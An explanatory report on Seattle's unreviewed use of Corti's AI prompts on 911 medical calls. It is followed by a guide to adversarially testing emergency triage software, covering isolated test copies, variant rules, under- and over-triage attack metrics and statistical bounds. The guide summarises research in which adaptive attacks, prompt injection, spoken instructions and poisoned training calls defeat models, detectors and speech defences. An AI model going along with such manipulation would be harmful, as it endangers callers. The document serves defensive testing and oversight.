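Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Corti's program has analysed every medical 911 call in the city since December 2023, but the city never assessed it under the ordinance, according to Beekman (2026), in *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*. The ordinance seems to cover the program, and Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he did not see how the program could escape a review.

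The fire department has put less intrusive technology through the process. In 2022, the city auditor reviewed its dispatch software, which recommends vehicles to send based on the reported problem and location (Garcia and Jones, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, 2022). In July 2026, the department proposed buying up to three drones and published a draft surveillance report, with summaries in eight languages. It also scheduled four public meetings and invited comments before a council vote. The department estimated that it would have used the drones 2,589 times in 2025, when it received 197,926 calls (*Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses*, 2026).

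The city's assessment, published on 31 August 2026, covers another Corti product, a note-taking app for paramedics in a pilot of at least six months. The Seattle Fire Department says crews will tell patients about the app and that patients can refuse it. A crew member must check the transcript and then the information a language model extracts from it. Callers whose words trigger the live prompts get no such notice or choice, although a prompt can affect whether an ambulance leaves right away.

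The assessment mentions no adversarial testing, and it would not address deliberate attacks even if it covered the prompts. The main rules it names are HIPAA, a federal health privacy law, and Washington's medical records law, both of which protect patients' information. The department says recent changes to HIPAA's security rule require testable controls. Such controls can show who opened a record, but not whether a false story or a corrupted transcript would send a caller to the nurse line.

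Corti has used Seattle's calls to train the software it supplies to the city, but the department says Corti does not train on what crews enter in the note-taking app. The risk of data poisoning therefore applies more to the prompts, which have had no public review. Fire officials could not describe their current contracts with Corti to Beekman, so the public cannot tell whether Corti has to check training calls or test the model against attacks.

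In 2019, one of Seattle's technology officers warned the fire department of another risk, that AI on medical calls could treat people unequally. Her concerns included accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that these recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". Acting on them could also have produced the error rates for honest callers that security testers need as a baseline.

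The council's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September 2026. Its chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track how long patients wait for ambulances ordered by the nurse line, and to consider time limits. The department removed both provisions from its contract with the ambulance company in 2022. Beekman reported that the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change. Tracking would also help the city count wrongly diverted patients.

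Fire chief Harold Scoggins said dispatchers, not the software, make the final decision, and councilmember Rob Saka said humans must stay in the loop (KIRO 7, *Humans must be in the loop*, 2026). Their statements describe who is responsible but are not evidence that dispatchers notice when a prompt is wrong.

No public assessment of the prompts seems to have followed. In early November 2026, experts were still calling on the city to suspend the prompts until it had completed one. The University of Washington had published no results or timetable for its evaluation, and the mayor's office had promised to give an update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI, according to an AI-assisted summary in NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI now used on all Seattle 911 medical*. Officials have not said whether the university will test the prompts with deliberately misleading calls.

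## How to run an adversarial test

No law or standard sets a pass mark for attacks on triage software, so whoever runs a test has to choose one, preferably before seeing any results. A call centre, a supplier or an outside auditor can follow the same basic procedure:

1. List the decisions that the software influences and the harm a wrong one could do.
2. Get written permission, and build a copy of the system that cannot reach a live line or a responder.
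3. Collect base calls, meaning ordinary calls whose correct priority is known.
4. Make altered versions of them, called variants, with a rule for how the software may respond to each.
5. Run both versions and score the differences.
6. Repair the faults, then test again on the old variants, on new ones and on the unaltered calls.
7. Repeat the test with call-takers using the software.

### Decisions, harms and permission

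The list of decisions keeps testers from measuring something easy but unimportant. In Seattle, Corti's prompts influence whether a caller goes to the nurse line, and the worst error would be to send someone with a heart attack there. On a line that Ava answers, the main decision is whether the caller reaches a person. Transcription mistakes matter only if they change a decision like these. For each decision, the centre should write down before the test how many errors it would accept in each direction, because once it has the results it may be tempted to accept whatever they are.

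Testers need written permission from the centre, the supplier and any other company whose network or servers they will use. It should list the systems, dates and methods it covers, and name a person who can stop the test at any time.

The supplier may not allow much access. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a 911 centre in a city of 900,000 people that uses machine translation. Its staff said that Microsoft gives them no access to the model or its training data, and that nobody was continuously evaluating whether the tool worked. Such a centre can still send inputs and record the outputs. It needs a separate test account, and a promise that the supplier will announce changes to the model, because otherwise it might test one version and use another.

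### A copy that cannot reach anyone

The copy should include everything that affects the output: the speech recogniser, the triage model, the alert threshold and the centre's own rules. It should not be connected to the dispatch system, and any message meant for a crew should go to a log instead. Testers can check this with a harmless call before the first attack.

Test calls must also stay out of the supplier's training data, where they would have the same effect as data poisoning. If the supplier's servers handle live calls for other centres, a simulated flood of calls could slow those live calls down, so that test must run on separate servers.

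A training system in Nashville shows that this kind of separation is practical. Language models play callers, and trainees answer on the same kind of phone equipment they would use for real calls (Chen and Ma, 2026, *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*). The system has no access to live emergency calls. In six months, 190 people used it for 1,120 sessions. An adversarial test could use the same arrangement.

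### Recordings, actors and simulated callers

Each source of base calls suits a different part of the test:

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | Real distress, speech and background noise | The caller cannot answer a new question |
| Actors | Can respond, improvise and lie | Expensive, and hard to repeat exactly |
| Simulated callers | Cheap in large numbers | May lack the features of real speech that cause errors |

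Recordings work less well once the software influences the conversation. If a variant causes a different prompt to appear, the call-taker may ask a question that the recording doesn't answer. Recordings are therefore best for testing the recogniser and the triage model, while tests of voice agents and call-takers need a caller who can respond.

Someone also has to decide the correct priority of each recorded call. Using the original call-taker's priority would count that person's mistakes as correct. The patient's diagnosis is not a perfect standard either, because a man with chest pain needs an ambulance even if he turns out to have indigestion. A reasonable compromise is for two experienced call-takers to judge each call independently, then use the patient's outcome to look for anything they missed.

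Actors take up a lot of staff time if the centre uses its own employees. *Sim911* (Chen, Chason and colleagues, 2024) calculates that traditional role-play for 12 trainees took 84 working hours, because each trainee took about 60 practice calls of 3.5 minutes and each call needed two experienced people. The role-play also covered a narrow range of callers, as only four of the 33 training scenarios the researchers reviewed involved someone from a vulnerable group, such as a person with limited English.

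Sim911, an earlier version of the Nashville simulator, drew on 11,841 recorded calls. Ten trainees and staff rated its realism 4.50 out of 5 on average. The score is encouraging but probably generous, because "neutral" was 2 on the scale instead of 3, and four of the paper's authors worked for the same department as the raters.

Simulated callers also need local knowledge, because a caller who gives a nonexistent address would mostly test the centre's address lookup. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a map service could find only 61% of the addresses given by GPT-4o alone, compared with 99% for their full system.

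Varying the callers may matter more than varying the incidents. Chen and Ma began by adding more types of incident, but the centre's experts found that differences between callers were more important. An adversarial test could have a calm native speaker and a panicked caller with limited English describe the same heart attack. This would also show whether an attack does more harm to callers whom the software already serves badly.

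Deleting names from recorded calls does not fully protect callers' privacy, since someone may recognise the voice, the address or the event. In the Nashville study, an ethics board and government agencies approved the work, participants could withdraw without penalty, and the researchers replaced identities with codes. They kept audio only for quality checks and then deleted it. For an adversarial test, the centre could protect callers further by keeping the original recordings on its computers and giving outside testers versions that actors had re-recorded with changed details. The re-recordings would lose some of the original noise and distress, so the centre's staff should still test the recogniser on the originals.

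Sending calls to an outside AI company needs a separate decision. Sim911 used past calls as examples for GPT-4o, which it accessed through OpenAI's servers. A centre that copied this design would have to find out whether it may share its calls and how long the company would keep them.

### DispatchMAS, a fully simulated call

In *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, language models play both the caller and the dispatcher. Each call starts with a patient from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. A language model chooses one of six kinds of caller:

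- the patient
- a bystander
- a relative or associate
- several callers at once
- someone who may have caused the emergency
- someone who does not share the dispatcher's language

It then writes a background story, which the simulated caller uses instead of the medical record, so that a caller playing a frightened relative does not recite a diagnosis. After each turn, a classifier assigns the call to one of 32 types of complaint or records that it has too little information. The program retrieves the instructions for that complaint, and the simulated dispatcher uses them to choose what to ask or advise next. Both the caller and the dispatcher imitate the style of five real 911 transcripts.

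Four physicians assessed 100 of these calls, including 20 that all four rated. They judged that the dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of cases, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and gave advice in 91%. They mostly scored the relevance of its questions 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated the number of questions lower, giving it a 3 in 37% of cases.

All seven questions on the physicians' form concerned the dispatcher's performance, so these ratings don't measure how realistic the caller was. The closest evidence comes from emotion-classification software, which labelled 31% of the caller's language as fearful and 25% as sad. This shows that the caller sounded upset, but not that real callers talk that way. The caller may also have been unusually easy for the simulated dispatcher to handle, because both had learned from the same five transcripts.

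Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not reproduce background noise or extreme emotion. It also estimates response times from the number of utterances, so it cannot measure how long an attack would delay a real alert. The patients come from hospital records, so the calls probably include few trivial complaints and no invented emergencies. DispatchMAS could supply many written conversations for testing a triage model, but a centre would need other calls to test speech recognition or over-triage.

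### Four ways to find failures

**Fixed cases** are the easiest to repeat, so a centre can use the same calls to compare two suppliers' products, or the old and new versions of one product. But a supplier who knows the cases can train its software to pass them, so the centre should keep some secret.

**Rule-based variation** changes one detail at a time across many calls. The police dispatch audit by Guey and colleagues is a good model because it used pairs of calls that differed in only one detail and shared even their opening and closing phrases. The researchers converted the police priorities into numbers from 1 to 5 and usually subtracted the average without the detail from the average with it. They reported failures to answer separately, since a refusal is not the same as a low priority. Their scenarios and code are public, so a centre could substitute its own streets and incidents.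 With this method, testers can tell what caused a change, but they find only the problems they thought to test for.

**Automated search** uses another model to look for failures. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested 16 models on medical exam questions. For each model, they sampled 100 questions it had answered correctly. An attacking model then had up to five rounds to cause a wrong answer by making any of six permitted kinds of change to the question. It could see the earlier answers and choose a new change or a combination. Every attempt started from the original question, so small distortions did not accumulate.

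On average, the attacks succeeded on 94% of the questions. Even the most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%. The results were fairly stable. Three complete runs on o3, another OpenAI model, averaged 77.3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a triage model would fail on a phone call. The most effective single change reversed the question, for example by asking which treatments were not the best. The model then had to select every option that fitted, and the researchers counted an incomplete selection as wrong. Pan and colleagues consider this change unlikely in practice. They find two others much more plausible: an impossible number, as from a typing error, and a misleading suggestion, such as that colleagues favour a particular diagnosis.

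Their second experiment is closer to triage. It used 192 open-ended health questions with criteria written by physicians, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. The attacker chose a criterion that a model had met and rewrote the question to make the model fail it. On average, the six models failed in about 76% of cases. This is a serious weakness, although the figure combines criteria of different importance, and a harmless rewrite would also have caused some failures. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

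Automated search cost about $8 to $12 for 100 exam questions, so a call centre could afford to repeat a text-based search after every update. Searching through audio would cost more.

**Human red teams** can find problems that nobody has written a rule for. At the 911 centre with the translation tool, two staff members from a victim services programme helped test it in their native languages. They had prepared phrases from real text messages, with dialect, typing errors, idioms and switches between languages. A red team for a triage model should similarly include people who know how callers speak, as well as security specialists and experienced call-takers.

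Prompts that people have found to cause failures can remain useful for years. Pan and colleagues reused 131 prompts that had caused false medical statements in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during an earlier exercise by an 80-person team. Newer commercial models still made such errors on 62.6% of them, and open models on 72.5%. The paper gives an overall average of 74%, which is inconsistent with these figures because it is higher than both. The researchers did not give people and automated search the same task, so the study does not show which finds more failures for the same money.

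It makes sense to use human testers before a product's first use and after major changes, and to run automated searches more often. Every confirmed failure can then become a fixed test case for later versions.

### Rules for a fair variant

A changed priority counts as a failure only if the variant gave the software no good reason to change it. Each variant therefore needs a rule, which testers should write before they run it:

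| What the tester changes | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| Wording or accent, with the same facts | Keep the same priority |
| Noise, gaps or a bad line | Keep or raise the priority, or pass the call to a person, but never lower the priority |
| A more serious symptom | Keep or raise the priority |
| A spoken instruction aimed at the software | Keep the same priority |
| A television or another conversation in the background | Keep the same priority, or ask who is speaking |
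| An invented emergency that sounds real | Give the same priority as a genuine call with the same content |

The rule for noise is cautious because noise removes information without providing any evidence that the patient is well. If p(x) is the priority of the original call and p(x′) is the priority of the noisy version, with higher numbers for more urgent calls, then the software passes if

p(x′) ≥ p(x), or it transfers the call to a person.

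Raising the priority can do harm, though. It is usually better to pass a noisy police call to a person. The test should still count how often the software raises the priority, because software that did so for every noisy call would satisfy the rule but be useless.

The last rule exists because a model cannot distinguish a convincing lie from the truth by the words alone. A test that uses a convincing false call therefore checks whether the centre as a whole notices contradictory evidence and passes it on to the police.

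People should check that the variants follow these rules. In Pan and colleagues' exam experiment, two physicians reviewed 100 altered questions for each of three kinds of change and found 86% to 97% of them valid. If 14% of variants are invalid, the testers' own errors could account for much of a low failure rate. For audio, call-takers who have not heard the original could listen to the variant and write down the facts. If they cannot make out that the patient has stopped breathing, the software should not be expected to, but it should still pass the call to a person.

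### What to measure

The attack success rate covers only calls that the software classified correctly before the attack. The two directions need separate scores:

under-triage attack success rate = correct calls that become too low ÷ calls correct before the attack

over-triage attack success rate = correct calls that become too high ÷ calls correct before the attack

A single error rate that combined under-triage with over-triage would hide the more dangerous fault behind the milder one. But a low rate of under-triage doesn't show that a system works well, as Adhipradhana, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) show in *DispatchRAG*. They tested models on 500 dashcam recordings of road accidents, of which 320 needed an ambulance. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only four of these, but it also sent an ambulance to 175 of the 180 accidents that did not need one. The researchers' own system sent 58 needless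 ambulances and missed 62 accidents that needed one. They call it the safest of the systems tested, which is debatable, since it missed far more of these accidents than Gemini did. The study did not involve attacks, but a model that calls almost everything urgent would do very well in an adversarial test that measured only lowered priorities.

**Delay** is how much later the alert comes with the attack than without it. Calls in which the alert never comes need a separate count, because the average delay leaves them out. If an attack delays five alerts by 20 seconds and suppresses another five, the average delay is 20 seconds, which makes the attack look much less harmful than it is.

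**The number of attempts** can change the result more than the quality of the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to criticise a comparison between two attacks on language models, one with 392 attempts per request and the other with one. Over 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each without any special attack. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best attack.

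For emergency calls, the main score should usually allow one attempt, because an attacker cannot replay a victim's call until the software makes a mistake. A score for many attempts is useful when the attacker could practise on a copy of the model, or when a hoaxer could keep ringing until one call got past a filter. A variant that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent calls.

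**Errors by the judge** also matter if the software produces speech or free text instead of a priority. Testers often use a language model to decide whether such an output counts as a failure. If the true failure rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

share of real failures the judge catches × α + share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags × (1 − α)

Suppose a voice agent fails on 1% of calls, and the judge scoring those calls catches 95% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. The measured failure rate would be about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. A judge can also distort comparisons between products. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. People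 should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each product.

### A worked example

Suppose a centre tests a triage model on 1,000 base calls. It classifies 900 correctly, gives 60 too high a priority and gives 40 too low a priority. The testers then add a designed noise to every call. In this invented example, the noise has no effect on the 100 calls that were already wrong:

| Priority | Unaltered calls | Calls with the noise |
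|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 819 |
| Too high | 60 | 96 |
| Too low | 40 | 85 |

The noise lowers the priority of 45 of the 900 correctly triaged calls, so the attack success rate towards under-triage is 45 ÷ 900 = 5%. It raises the priority of another 36, a rate of 4% towards over-triage. The 100 calls that were already wrong do not count towards either rate, because the attack did not cause those errors. But those errors matter to patients, so the centre should also report that the total share of calls with too low a priority rose from 4.0% to 8.5%.

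Next, the testers add random noise of the same loudness, which lowers 18 of the 900 calls (2%). The design of the noise therefore accounts for only three of the five percentage points. A recogniser that handles ordinary bad lines better might remove some of the other two.

Call-takers then assess the same recordings without seeing the model's output. Different people should hear the two versions of each call, so that nobody remembers the clear one. Suppose they give too low a priority to 5.0% of the unaltered calls and 5.5% of the noisy ones. In that case, the model was slightly safer than the call-takers on unaltered calls but clearly less safe under attack. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the call-takers, who would normally ask the caller to repeat anything they could not hear.

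### Repair and retest

The supplier now retrains the model on some of the noisy calls. To find out whether this has worked, the testers need noises that the supplier has not seen, preferably from a different team:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered calls, correct | 900 | 860 |
| Unaltered calls, too high | 60 | 105 |
| Unaltered calls, too low | 40 | 35 |
| Lowered by the original noise | 45 of 900 (5.0%) | 9 of 860 (1.0%) |
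| Lowered by new noises | 54 of 900 (6.0%) | 43 of 860 (5.0%) |

The repair looks excellent on the original noise, but the results on the new noises suggest that the model has mostly learned to recognise one attack. The repaired model also gives too high a priority to 45 more unaltered calls in every thousand. If the base calls reflected the centre's normal mix, a centre that receives 500,000 calls a year would make 22,500 more of these errors annually. The centre would probably be right to reject this repair, because it would make the service worse for honest callers every day and give little protection against a new attack.

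The original and repaired models also classify different calls correctly before the attack, so their attack success rates are calculated over different sets of calls. A repair could seem to help only because the repaired model misclassifies the most easily attacked calls even without an attack, so they are no longer counted. The testers should therefore also compare the two models on the calls that both classified correctly before the attack.

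### Testing with call-takers present

The last stage tests the whole chain, from the caller's voice to the final priority, because the harm an error does depends on how the call-taker responds to it. The call-taker may notice a wrong output before it does any harm, but even a small error may do a lot of harm if it stops them from asking the next question. This stage uses training phones, with no real callers waiting for help.

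The fairest design assigns calls at random to four conditions: with or without the software, and with or without the attack. The results might extend the worked example like this:

| Who sets the priority | Too low, unaltered calls | Too low, noisy calls |
|---|---|---|
| Call-takers alone | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Model alone | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Call-takers who see the model's priority | 3.0% | 6.5% |

Here the software reduces under-triage by two percentage points on ordinary calls and increases it by one point on noisy ones. It would do more harm than good only if more than two-thirds of calls contained the attack. That is a strong argument for keeping the software, but it still makes under-triage more likely for a person whose call is attacked. The centre could keep most of the benefit by hiding the model's priority whenever the line is bad.

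This stage should also include invented emergencies. Testers can pair each one with a genuine emergency of the same kind and compare how call-takers handle them. A call-taker who gets better at spotting hoaxes may also start to doubt real callers, so the test should count both effects. It can also measure whether call-takers question a story less when the software has already marked it as urgent.

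Call-takers should know that the exercise includes false and altered calls, and agree to take part. This warning will make them more suspicious than on a normal shift. Spreading a few of these calls among many ordinary practice calls over several weeks would reduce the effect, though not remove it. The centre should also use call-takers who are not needed on the live lines that day.

To help locate each error, the log should record the audio, the transcript, the model's score, what appeared on the screen and what the call-taker did, all with times. People's explanations are less reliable. In Nashville, a trainee reported a system error after getting no credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address but not verified it, and Chen and Ma think that such reports often come from stress.

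Software can help check whether call-takers followed the centre's procedures. The Nashville researchers translated 1,651 requirements into formal rules and used a language model only for narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker had asked for the address within the first three turns. On 1,244 real calls, their method agreed with experts 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, against 87.8% for the best method that relied on a language model alone. The researchers' method could score a large test cheaply, but people should still review every call in which a patient got too low a priority.

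### Who may see the results

The full results contain working attacks, so only the testers, the centre's security staff and the engineers who repair the software need the complete set. Other centres that use the same product need a prompt warning and instructions for any temporary protection, such as turning off a feature, but not the attack recordings.

Call-takers should learn which kinds of error the software makes, because they have to catch those errors. Their individual scores should not go to managers for disciplinary use, or call-takers may refuse to take part or stop reporting mistakes.

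The centre can give the public and elected officials a summary of the error rates, the kinds of attack tested, the number of attempts allowed and the faults that remain, leaving out any recording or wording that would help an attacker. The centre and the supplier should agree on what the summary will include before the test begins, because a supplier that can veto publication afterwards has a reason to do so if the results are bad.

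## What the tests cannot show

If a triage model gives an acceptable priority to all 3,000 altered calls in a test, it could still fail on about one such call in a thousand, and much more often on calls unlike those tested. The results can be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate for similar calls, but not for a kind of attack that nobody tried, however many calls the test includes.

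### How much a clean result proves

If a model fails on a share p of calls, and the calls are independent, the chance of n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system handles 3,000 test calls without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this calculation the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, warns that finding no cases does not show that a drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

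Rare failures can easily escape a test of this size:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 500,000 similar calls | Chance that 3,000 test calls show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 500 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 74% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 97% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The paper comes from a company's research lab and relies on assumed failure rates, but anyone can check the calculations.

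### Why 3,000 calls may be worth only 97

The rule of three fails if the calls are not independent. Suppose the testers wrote 20 scripts and had 150 voices read each one. A model that handles a script correctly in one voice will probably handle it correctly in most of the others, so the later voices add less information. The within-script correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if calls from the same script are no more alike than other calls, and 1 if all 150 voices always give the same result. With m voices per script and a correlation of 0.2:

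design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 149 × 0.2 = 30.8

effective number of calls = 3,000 ÷ 30.8 ≈ 97

The rule of three then gives a bound of about 3% instead of 0.1%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scripts and gives a bound of about 1% in this example. At that average rate, roughly 14% of scripts would produce at least one failure among 150 voices, and a test of 20 scripts would find no failures only 5% of the time.

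| Within-script correlation | Effective calls | Bound from the shortcut | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0185 | about 800 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% | 14% |

The value of 0.0185 comes from *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006), which reports it as the median for 112 measurements of patients grouped by medical practice. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0.00 and 0.20. Voices reading the same words probably have more in common than patients at the same practice, so 0.2 may be too low for scripted calls. If the test produces no failures, there are none to compare, so the testers would have to estimate the correlation from the model's scores or from an earlier version that did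 fail.

Writing new scripts helps more than adding voices. If the 3,000 calls instead used 300 scripts in ten voices each, the same correlation would give a bound of 0.2% to 0.3%.

Replaying a call also adds less information than a new call would. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics program for testing language models, cites work in which the margin of error more than tripled once researchers accounted for repeated runs of the same item. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic, which reported that its model Claude 2 gave harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot calculate what share of all answers was harmful.

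### The attacker chooses the call

Even a valid bound on the failure rate applies only to calls chosen in the same way as the test calls. Suppose a model fails whenever a caller uses a certain phrase, which occurs in one genuine call in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 calls has only a 3% chance of including such a call. The model's overall failure rate is 0.001%, well below the bound, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make the model fail every time.

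Tests built from known attacks may miss new ones, because attackers can change their methods. Kaur thinks a public collection of real attacks on language models is more urgent than larger versions of the existing tests. Testers of triage models have even fewer real examples to use, since no publicly recorded hoax seems to have been aimed at such a model.

A test therefore needs adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the defence and revise until they work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that testers must adapt their attacks again if the developers change the defence after the test. A supplier that repairs a fault and then replays only the old attack has not met this standard.

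### Defences that passed their developers' tests

Research on image recognition shows that a developer's own tests can mislead. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on disrupting the calculations that attackers use to search for harmful changes to an image. That search failed, but a different one could still find such changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks, which are not tailored to the defence, "necessary but not sufficient".

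Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 defences whose developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all of them. Test results also depend on the tester's tools. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that tailors its attacks to each defence. On 10 of the 24 defences tested, the number of successful attacks it found was 3.0% to 50.8% higher than with the leading standard tool.

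Defences for language models show the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against requests for forbidden content. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

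People were still better attackers than software. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. That comparison favours the people somewhat, because many of them could attempt each scenario.

These percentages do not predict how often an attack on a call centre would work. The researchers had plenty of computing power and could make many attempts. When they attacked a detector, their program also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a phone caller would not. The results do show that a near-zero failure rate on a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a system would withstand a determined attacker.

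Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models through material the models had to read, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model can make a real difference even if none is safe.

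Progress in speech recognition looks smaller. *TransferBreaker* (2026) presents a defence that substantially reduced the success of attacks prepared on one recogniser and used on another. But when the attacker knew almost everything about the system, the word error rate was 43.1%, only slightly below the 45.0% for a standard defence. The new defence also raised the error rate on ordinary speech to 18.9%, from 16.4% for a recogniser trained without one, and this increase would matter more to most callers than how the system performs under attack.

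Simple processing can stop an attack on an audio-language model if the attack wasn't designed to withstand it. Sadasivan and colleagues found that compressing the sound with the neural codec EnCodec stopped nearly all of their original attacks. But another of their defences, slightly shifting the timing of the sound, failed against an attack they had prepared to withstand it. Roh and colleagues later built attacks that survived compression.

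### What a mathematical guarantee covers

For some models, developers can prove that no small change to an input will alter the output. For example, if a model scores a call by adding up word weights that each lie between −2 and +2, replacing one word changes the score by at most 4. A call that scores 5 points above the alert threshold will therefore still trigger the alert whichever single word an attacker replaces, even if no tester has tried that replacement.

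A guarantee for sound has the same form. For a particular recording x, it states that

f(x + d) = f(x) for every disturbance d with |dᵢ| ≤ ε

A mathematical guarantee is stronger than any number of successful tests, but only for disturbances within the limit ε. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes attacks on defences with such guarantees. One of them, the Shadow Attack, made changes that were larger than the limit but that people would still hardly notice, so it did not disprove the mathematics.

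The size of a change is also a poor measure of how much it alters the meaning. Turning "not breathing" into "now breathing" replaces one word, so the alert would remain under the guarantee in the example. That is right if the recogniser misheard the caller, but it may be wrong if the patient has recovered. Rephrasing a whole sentence can keep its meaning but change too many words for the guarantee to apply. If the model's original output was wrong, the guarantee only shows that small changes will not correct it.

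A guarantee that small disturbances won't change a model's output does not show whether a call is true. A model could provably give an invented shooting the same high priority despite any small disturbance, and the police would still be responding to a hoax.

Guarantees are more useful for the rules around a model than for the model itself. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) separates a proven rule about who may authorise an action from the language model's resistance to attacks, which its developers could only measure. The rule sits outside the model, and none of 12 attempts to authorise an action broke it. A centre could similarly prove that its software never lowers a call-taker's priority, provided the software always uses the higher of the call-taker's priority and its own. The proof would hold whatever the caller said, but it would not show that the call-taker's priority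 was right.

### Differences between the test and real use

Actors and simulated callers may not reproduce real panic, unfamiliar accents or a failing phone line. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their medical study, in which a language model generated the changes of tone. Even a small gap can push the real error rate above the statistical bound. If 5% of real calls have a line fault that no test call had, and the model gives 10% of them the wrong priority, those calls alone produce an overall error rate of 0.5%. That is five times the bound from 3,000 independent test calls with no errors.

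The right priority may also be uncertain. If three physicians were each right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote like the one that Gourabathina and colleagues used would still be wrong in 2.8% of cases. A perfect model would appear to fail in those cases, and a model could appear perfect only by repeating the physicians' mistakes. A claimed failure rate of 0.1% means little if the labels are this unreliable.

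Leaving out the calls experts dispute would make the labels more reliable, but it could make the model look more robust than it is. In the studies of ChatGPT Health and police dispatch, irrelevant details mainly affected borderline cases. A better approach is to accept any priority the experts consider reasonable and report the disputed calls separately.

Results also go out of date. The supplier may update the model or its instructions, the centre may change the alert threshold, and hoaxers may get better voice generators. Organisers of language model tests have responded by repeating them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of one public prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Emergency software may change more slowly, but a test run before the last update was still run on a different version.

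Call-takers who know they are being tested will also be more suspicious than usual. In an exercise, one call in ten might be false, compared with one in 50,000 at the centre in the earlier example, so call-takers may check the software's suggestions more carefully than they would late in a long shift. Testing the model alone avoids this problem but leaves out the person who decides. In Copenhagen, a model that was more sensitive than the call-takers did not significantly improve their recognition of cardiac arrests.

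### Whether secrecy helps

APCO and NENA are developing training on AI-generated hoax calls. In the NPR story that KBIA republished, an official from each declined to give details because published material could help people train AI to deceive call-takers. This concern is reasonable, especially for the exact questions call-takers will ask, because a hoaxer who knew them could prepare answers.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because secrets tend to leak. In a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps, Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence that relied on a hidden instruction. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time when they knew how the defence worked, and still succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't.

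Keeping the questions secret may help more on an emergency line, because a hoaxer gets only a few attempts and little feedback. But many call-takers have to be trained, and hoaxers can learn some of the questions by calling.

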